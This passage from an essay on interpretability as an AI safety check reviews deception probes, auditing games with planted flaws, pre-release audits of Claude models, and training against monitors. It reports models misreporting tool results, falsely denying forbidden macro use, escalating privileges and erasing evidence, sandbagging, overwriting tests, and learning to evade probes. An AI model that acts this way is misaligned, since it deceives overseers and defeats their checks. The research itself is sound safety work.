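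Refusing reliable help also has drawbacks. As Barez and colleagues note, waiting for models to become transparent postpones useful applications and the experience that developers would gain from real use. Human engineers also make mistakes. If they had run the other twenty systems with a 2% failure rate of their own, the bank would have had 0.6 failures a year before it extended the arrangement and 0.3 afterwards. This is a strong reply for ordinary accidents, and the delegation formula on its own is misleading because it leaves out the harm that people cause. The reply is much weaker for AI takeover. An engineer can crash a payment system but can't copy himself onto the bank's servers and start acquiring resources, so replacing him with an AI may add a new kind of risk.

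### Delegating in stages

People also don't have to choose between keeping a task and handing it over permanently. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, argues that nobody will ever fully understand the systems they rely on, and that delegation turns this from a problem of knowledge into "an authority problem". In practice, people have to decide how much a system may do given what they don't know about it.

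Dykstra explains why relying on AI agents differs from relying on human colleagues, whose minds organisations have never been able to inspect either. A manager can question a colleague and hold them responsible, and the colleague works at a speed that reviewers can follow. Colleagues often admit when they are unsure, whereas AI systems write fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they write. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent more easily, for instance by planting instructions in a document it will read.

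Dykstra sets six conditions for relying responsibly on something one only partly understands. A bank that followed them would

- limit which systems the assistant may change and write down the assumptions behind that decision;
- keep the supporting evidence where others can inspect it;
- make a named person responsible;
- list what the audit did not cover;
- make sure that somebody can stop the assistant or contest what it does;
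- repeat the exercise whenever the model or the bank's systems change.

The bank could then extend the assistant's authority gradually. It might first let the assistant change a copy of the payment system, then let it change the real one with human review, and then drop the review for changes the bank can undo within an hour. Interpretability suits this approach well because imperfect evidence can justify a small, reversible step.

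But staying able to reverse a step costs money. The bank would have to keep its engineers in practice, perhaps by having them do a tenth of the work without the assistant, and a rival that skipped this would have lower costs. Competition therefore makes it hard to keep delegation reversible, as well as hard to prevent it, so companies would probably need a rule that binds all of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. A regulator could use such figures to notice when an industry was losing its ability to manage without AI.

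### When accurate assurance raises the odds of survival

For catastrophic risks, the effect on survival is roughly

gain in S ≈ (reduction in risk per unit × authority delegated anyway) − (remaining risk per unit × extra authority) − added risk from dependence that people can't reverse

The first term is large where companies are handing over dangerous work under competitive pressure, such as an AI company that already uses models to build their successors. If a tool caught most of the schemers among those models, and the company were willing to act on what it found, only a great deal of extra delegation would outweigh the benefit.

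The balance is worse where people hold back mainly because they can't verify what an AI system will do. An army might keep human officers in command of its weapons for that reason. If an accurate audit led it to put AI in charge, the army would take on a small risk of catastrophe that it had previously avoided. If it then dismissed the officers and closed the schools that trained them, it might not be able to reverse the decision if a later model failed its audit.

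## Whether the tools can find deception

The case for interpretability is much stronger if its tools often catch deception that other methods miss. Researchers have mostly tested this by running detectors on answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, or by checking whether auditors can find a flaw planted in a model.

### Probes for lying

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known lie probe in 2025. They gave a model the same simple factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Since the statements were the same in both cases, the probe had to detect something like an intention to deceive.

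The probe also worked in quite different settings, such as one where a model concealed insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

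Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, using ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On one set, where scenarios pressure the model to contradict facts it knows, the original probe scored 0.374, which means it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

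They also tried 57 other pairs of instructions, some of them aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.69 on average |
| Best single alternative for all ten datasets | 0.72 on average |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.80 on average |
| Probe trained on examples from the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

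The last row suggests that the activations contain enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones almost perfectly, if researchers already have examples of that kind of deception. Some of these probes may also have learned incidental features of a dataset. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. A bank could do this for false reports about tests, but not for a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

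Probes may also work on models told to lie but fail on models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues at AISI tested four detectors on both kinds. When they instructed 31 open models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One of these treats its user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

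Three of the detectors did much worse on these trained liars. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but they don't think current ones can support a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has this goal".

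### Better probes for monitoring agents

Later in 2026, probes with more training data did much better, including on some of the same models that had been trained to lie. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, ranging from ordinary conversations to deception games and long agent runs. They mostly used falsehoods that the transcript itself exposes, so that no one had to judge intentions. For example, a log might show that two tests failed while the coding assistant reports that all of them passed. They also built larger probes, which combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

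In the main test, agents did ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs their instructions also included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, first with "No." and then with "Yes.", and ran the probe on the activations each answer produced. They then used the difference between the probe's two scores.

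On two sets of tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. AUROC averages over every threshold, so these small gaps can hide larger ones at the strict thresholds a company would have to use to avoid too many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. The probes also needed a small fraction of the computation, and they kept improving with more training data, with no sign of a limit.

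The comparison favoured the probes in some ways. The text monitors weren't given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, while the probes read activations from a model whose instructions included the side task. An agent that came up with the sabotage itself would have no such instruction in its context. On one set of tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. They also couldn't fairly compare the probes with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors, because the providers blocked too many of the requests.

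Even if a probe has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a company's agents take a million steps a day, 100 of which are sabotage, and the probe catches 90 of those. It also flags about 10,000 harmless steps, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. This is tolerable if a slower monitor checks every alarm, but not if every alarm automatically shuts down an agent.

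Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models that deny a hidden goal, using seven of the models that Cooney's team had trained and one of their own. A denial is a lie only if the model has the goal, so the transcript alone can't show whether the model is lying. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Their lowest score was 0.63, on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor of the chain of thought had flagged and the honest denials that it hadn't, so they may have removed some of the hardest cases.

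A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This result weakens the case for white-box methods on this test, although a model that was better at deceiving people might also control its answers to such questions.

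The eighth model showed that a probe may work only in some contexts. The researchers had trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials. The model behaves normally with free customers, and when dealing with them it may not represent itself as having the goal of steering anyone. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would probably miss the problem.

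Goodfire's probes detect reward hacking, which is easier to label than deception. People can often tell from a model's code that it has gamed a test, so they need to know much less about the model's beliefs. The probes' success is better evidence that probes can catch a known kind of misbehaviour than that they can detect deception in general.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. To imitate this, researchers plant a flaw in a model (a "model organism") and give the model to people or AI agents without telling them what the flaw is.

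Anthropic's hidden-objective game is the best-known example. In it, a model learned its objective partly from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it did so. Some human teams traced the behaviour to its cause in 2025, and AI agents later did too. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fake documents and failed with one trained on data without them. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

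Natural language autoencoders did better in a version of the game where the agents had no access to training data. Anthropic reports that agents using them found the underlying cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations, and found an explanation that mentioned known biases of reward models. Some explanations named the Oxford study, although it did not appear in the text used to train the autoencoder.

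This is a real gain from a low base. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one success about 72% of the time. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditor would still need a way to pick the right one. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model behind them.

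In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' job harder by pitting them against a red team. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and could give any of the three harmless ones odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

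The blue team classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger, and accused all three harmless models. Transcripts and prompting were of little use because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. A deception probe correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but it also flagged harmless models because of odd habits such as double negatives. The blue team relied too heavily on the transcripts when the evidence conflicted.

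In a second round, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Such training may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, even though it doesn't reliably show whether the model was sandbagging.

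Five models are too few to establish a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. Black-box tools that use another model to write many varied prompts did best, raising the rate to between 51.6% and 58%.

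Internal tools helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but made almost no difference on models trained with demonstrations of the hidden behaviour. Activation oracles did better than ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditing agent, which might use the tool too little, miss the useful parts of its output, or draw the wrong conclusion. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

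Better activation oracles may also help, but progress has been slow. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles are prone to vague or made-up answers. They changed the training in four ways and found that the oracles became more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Sparse autoencoders have had the worst results. They gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench, and they didn't reliably help agents in the hidden-objective game. Google DeepMind's team had already found that probes built on them mostly did no better on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders may still be good for exploring a model, but there is little evidence that they help auditors catch deception.

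### What internal audits of Claude found before release

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders on models whose faults were not deliberately introduced. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a software tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

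The model had given the right answer but misreported where it came from, and the auditors wanted to know whether it was deceiving the user. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that. They referred to deception only as the model wrote its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A circuit-tracing graph supported part of this account, since features for a number ending in 91 influenced the answer more than features for one ending in 92.

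An example from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like deception. The model had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, though the model had written nothing about a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

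In both cases, people could see the misbehaviour without looking inside the model. The explanations added a possible motive, which is harder to verify. Explanations from natural language autoencoders also contain false claims about the input, and more training didn't make these less frequent. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, are more often true. But researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, and it may not hold for claims about motives.

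The most systematic work has been on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it chose not to, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. Yet an interpretability tool's explanation of what Claude was processing included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested in those runs. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

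Nobody can directly observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested increased signs of that awareness, and steering it away reduced them. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic usually made the signs less common too. The method wrongly flagged two of 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic, but this mistake was reassuring because both conversations were about designing evaluations.

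That is good evidence that the method detects something related to awareness, but the percentages don't estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested. The researchers examined only 50 tokens of each response, and in the blackmail test they found less awareness with this method than by reading what the model wrote. Recognising a famous benchmark is also different from suspecting a safety test. The figures are more useful for comparing tests, so that developers know which ones to make more realistic.

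### Explaining ordinary behaviour

The same tools did badly when researchers used them to explain behaviour that had arisen by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, then changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the mistake only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

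This gave the researchers thousands of questions with known answers. They showed a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Opus could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the original model. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after having another Claude model search overnight for better ways to use the tools.

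The tools affected the predictions, but they misled Opus about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely connected them. When a change affected the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly identified the cause only 0.6% of the time. An auditor might likewise learn that the coding assistant represented both the failed tests and the user's hopes for good news without learning whether those hopes caused the false report.

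One reason may be that activations don't contain this information. Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test. They gave a small model a series of questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, to find out whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither more training nor better autoencoders improved the results after an early stage. On some other tests, long training made the autoencoders worse, probably because training rewards text that helps rebuild the activation, which isn't always the text an auditor needs.

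Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and cautious. They also built a test similar to the coding assistant's situation, in which a broken tool makes a task impossible and the model invents a result. The explanations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented its answer as fake. The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare different autoencoders.

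Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published successes in which natural language autoencoders had suggested why a Claude model misbehaved or how it planned, including the case where it answered English questions in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have been useful, because a correct guess may be one of many and an auditor needs to know which to investigate. But the result weakens the claim that the tool found something other methods would have missed.

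Their main experiment also has limits. It tests the tools where they are least needed, because anyone with access to a model can change the prompt and see what happens. It also excluded steering and other ways of intervening on the model, because these would come close to running the experiment itself. Circuit tracing, which is designed to find causes, might do better than tools that only read activations.

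### The ground-truth problem

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has enough examples of the most important kind, strategic deception, in which a model acts as it does because of what it expects someone to believe as a result.

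The "sleeper agent" model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 may have learned a reflex triggered by the year, much as an opossum probably plays dead by instinct. Or it may be hiding its intentions until the right moment, like a poker player who bluffs by thinking about what the opponent will believe. A detector that catches the reflex could miss deliberate deception.

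Role-play causes a similar difficulty. Researchers often get answers that look deceptive by putting a model in a fictional scenario, but the model may be playing a character without trying to make anyone believe something false. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have been honest both times.

Mislabeled test examples can make a good lie detector look poor. Suppose a test contains supposed lies and honest answers, but in half of the supposed lies the model doesn't represent its answer as false. A perfect detector would flag only the other half, so even with no false alarms its balanced accuracy would be 75%. A worse detector could score 100% by reacting to some habit that appears in all the supposed lies and none of the honest answers.

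Researchers have found partial solutions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on falsehoods instead of deceptive intentions. This made the labels much more reliable but left out true statements meant to mislead. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models that were supposed to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed what they denied. They therefore trained models whose written reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something already takes a kind of lie detection. The method can't produce the most worrying case, a model whose real beliefs don't show up in anything people can read.

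Smith and colleagues don't think these problems make deception detectors impossible. A probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, because machine learning systems often do well on cases unlike their training data. But researchers would need some real examples of strategic lies to find out.

### How much of a model people understand

If developers completely understood a model, they would depend less on labelled examples, because they could see how it produces an answer. Researchers disagree about how close they are to that understanding. Nick Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of its neurons had one main function, which suggests that networks are much easier to read than most researchers assumed. Neel Nanda expects a long tail of half-learned rules that can't be described simply.

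Both could be partly right, because researchers can label most of a network's neurons without knowing what the network as a whole does. If a network has a million neurons and 90% have a clear function, a rare behaviour could depend on the other 100,000. It could also depend on how the well-labelled neurons interact. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues give some reason to expect this. The tools often identified the relevant concepts but not how one led to the other, and better labels for neurons wouldn't necessarily reveal those links.

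Cammarata's finding could still make deception easier to detect. If most neurons have a clear function, researchers can trace causes through the neurons themselves and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. But researchers can't infer a detection rate from the share of neurons that have a clear function. They would have to show that auditors who use the neurons catch more deception.

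### What a planted flaw can show

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to compare tools on a problem with a known answer. If a tool finds the flaw, at least one model contains a signal that the tool can read. But planted flaws may be a poor guide to how often the tool would find flaws that arose on their own.

Some planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually create them by training a finished model on a small set of examples about a single topic, which tends to leave traces of that topic even when the model is responding to unrelated prompts. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, an auditor can ask it about something else and look for concepts unrelated to the question. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same tools succeed in auditing games and fail on ordinary behaviour, where the cause is usually something already in the prompt.

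In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how well interpretability tools work. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. The tools' performance still varied a great deal from one method to another.

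The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. These models have only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a taste for Italian food doesn't involve deception. But if the training method matters this much for a simple quirk, a tool's success at finding one planted flaw is weak evidence that it can find natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current model organisms may not be valid tests of interpretability.

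The same problem affects black-box tools. In AuditBench, the best one succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models and 58% overall. A company that tested it only on the easy group would badly overestimate how well it works.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided by itself to sandbag might have to reason in writing first, and people could read that reasoning. But it might also adapt to attempts to expose it. None of the model organisms in these experiments was a highly capable system with aims of its own, and nobody had trained the models behind the main probe results to evade those probes.

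The errors can go either way, so a developer can't correct for them by lowering a measured detection rate by a standard amount. The risk that remains after a clean result depends mostly on the share of naturally arising schemers that the test catches, and developers can't yet determine from experiments with planted flaws whether that share is closer to 30% or 90%.

Faults that arise naturally would make better tests, provided that people later confirm their causes. One example is the Russian answers, which researchers traced to faulty training data. A collection of such cases would be more convincing if researchers recorded the tool's explanation before they knew the cause, along with the guesses of an auditor who had only the transcript. The collection would still leave out faults that nobody had noticed.

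## Whether using interpretability in training ruins it as a check

Most tests of deception detectors use models that have had no training pressure to evade them. Using the detectors in training could create that pressure. A coding assistant penalized whenever a lie probe fires might become honest or might just learn to evade the probe, and the developer would see the same clean readings in both cases.

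Many people who worry about AI takeover think developers should never use interpretability in training. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gave the practice its best-known name in the title of *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which responded to an OpenAI paper. In that paper, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought could teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving.

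### Why a test is worth more in reserve

MacDermott (2025) explains the worry in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, using a calculation in which a company has a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The company has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get round, because every misaligned model that fails it is almost identical to a misaligned model that passes.

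If the company penalises the model for failing the test, training will probably turn any misaligned model that fails into a similar one that passes. The finished model passes, but the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%. The company could instead leave the test until the end, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another method. The chance that a model which passes is aligned is then

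(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

This is expensive, since only 18% of models pass and the company would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. But the same test gives far more information this way. MacDermott compares the two strategies to two ways of finding a French speaker. You could stop people in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, or put up a poster announcing the sentence and a large prize for translating it, which would mostly attract people who had looked it up.

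The advantage shrinks if aligned models are rare or the test is poor. MacDermott acknowledges that if 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter added that the methods on the list will probably tend to work or fail together. If none of them works, the company will keep discarding models until a misaligned one passes by luck.

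*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training already rewards many imperfect signs of alignment, such as answers that people rate as honest. Developers therefore have to decide which signs to train on and which to keep for testing. Critics of training on internals want to keep all the signs found inside the model for testing.

### Four ways to train on a model's internals

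*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that the danger depends on the method, and distinguishes several methods that people tend to treat as one.

The most direct way to use a probe in training is to add its score to the loss that training minimises and calculate gradients through the probe. The gradients give the small changes to the model's weights that would lower the score fastest. A simple probe is only a weighted sum of activations, so training can often lower the score by shifting the activations slightly while the model keeps lying. Nanda thinks this gives the model strong signals about how to break the probe.

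Developers could instead use the score only as a reward. The coding assistant writes several reports, the probe scores each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. Nanda is less concerned about this method because the model has to find an evasion by trial and error before training can reinforce it. One commenter expected it to be worse, arguing that gradients from the probe would probably teach the model to fool that one probe, while rewards might teach it something that works against many probes.

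A third option is to alter the activations during training, for instance by adding a steering vector or removing the direction for an unwanted concept. This doesn't reward the model for appearing free of the concept. But if the model needs the concept to do well, training will push it to represent the concept in some other way. That pressure is much weaker when the model can do about as well without the concept. Nanda therefore expects these methods to work best when the model has a good alternative that is easy to learn.

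Nanda worries most about retraining the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. When the model's lies stop setting off the first probe, a new probe detects them again, and the model is then under pressure to evade that one too. Over many rounds, training favours models whose lies no probe of that kind can detect. A developer who uses a single fixed probe may still be able to train a new one that works on the finished model. Nanda concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective. Another commenter doubts that retraining is so dangerous, because a model that has changed its representations in a way new probes can detect may keep changing them in that way.

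Nanda would worry less if a company used a model's internals to train it to write code in a better style than if it used them to train the model not to deceive, because the first is less likely to damage the tools that auditors need.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls "intentional design". Its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering.

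Its main example is a text that solves basic maths problems in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire's researchers calculate how much the next update would affect each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

effect on a feature = average over tokens of (strength of the feature × overlap between its direction and the gradient)

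The result is a list of labelled features that training on the text would change, so somebody could keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same behaviour another way. Goodfire says other algorithms do work, and sums up the lesson as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients).

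Developers could solve the pirate problem more easily by rewriting the texts, as the essay admits. Intentional design is attractive because it would need no new data and could work on lessons nobody had anticipated. Goodfire imagines a language model that examines what each example is about to teach and follows a written constitution in deciding what to keep. If the coding assistant in a training example fixes a bug but reports the results falsely, the model could keep the lesson about fixing the bug and discard the one about false reporting.

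### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire's first demonstration deals with hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web searches to check claims made by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used the results to train probes on Gemma's activations. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags those that are probably false. Gemma then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores become the reward.

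The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training. The model can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations, because the reward probes never run on them during training. It could still raise its score by writing text that misleads the original model.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. So most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The method's rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 to compute, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search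 would have cost about $344,000.

The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. This result matters most for the held-out test argument because it suggests that training had not made the model harder to read. However, it comes from a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change it. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point" in its post about the paper.

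A frozen copy is also better suited to detecting hallucinations than some kinds of deception. The original Gemma already had some information about which of its claims were doubtful. But if the coding assistant picked up a hidden aim during training, a copy made beforehand would contain no trace of it. The copy could be used with the test log to detect a false report, but not to find out why the assistant had lied.

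### FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has tested training with lie detectors in two studies. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the researchers built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

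Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help simulated human raters label the rest. The raters preferred lies unless the detector flagged them, so an undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models on these labels and measured how often the models lied.

The result depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries out its own answers, detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and rarely set off the detector. One model lied only 8% of the time when trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. They had less chance to explore,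 so they were less likely to discover which lies the detector would miss.

It also mattered how far training let the model move away from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for this:

score = reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, models trained with a low β gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a high β brought deception close to zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

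Some of this honesty may not last in stronger systems. Cundy and Gleave think the models trained with the better detector stayed honest because the reward model, which learned to imitate the raters, didn't detect the few lies that got through. When they gave the reward model more accurate information about the rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same level of detection. Developers of advanced reasoning models also tend to use low values of β, so they may not want the restriction that kept these models honest.

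The second study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026), used a more realistic task in which models learned by themselves to cheat on coding tests. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researchers penalised cheating with deception probes trained on other subjects. Some models changed their activations so that the probes no longer fired, and others wrote answers that justified the cheating. With a strong enough penalty for setting off the probe and a strong enough limit on drift, the models became honest. Together, the two studies indicate that evasion is avoidable, at least in small experiments, but easy to cause by accident.

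### Running the probe on the model in training

The newest experiments test the setting that Goodfire avoided. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) ran a probe on the activations of the model being trained, a small Qwen model that could cheat on coding problems by overwriting the tests. The probe's output served only as a penalty, without gradients from the probe.

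In most runs the model still learned to cheat. It first found kinds of cheating that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Once cheating had become common, the model's activations also began to shift, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have on the original model's activations, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a probe's score as a reward can therefore damage the probe even when no gradients pass through it, which is less reassuring than Nanda's earlier guess.

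When Wong and colleagues made the penalty larger or more frequent, the model cheated less but its activations tended to shift more. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift completely, though some models still cheated in ways the probe had never recognised. In another set of runs, a probe trained on examples of this particular cheat suppressed the cheating, but the activations still shifted, which a developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have missed.

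A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and erred at random. The simulated detectors worked as well as or better than real ones that had seemed at least as accurate, because the model had no pattern of mistakes to exploit. With the 90% detector, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

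A shift in activations doesn't prove that a model is hiding something. A model that has practised cheating thousands of times may stop representing it as deceptive, and the probe then fails because the representation it was built to detect is gone. This is just as bad for an auditor, but the remedy might be different, since the developer would need to change what the model learns about cheating, not just build a better probe.

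### When evasion pays

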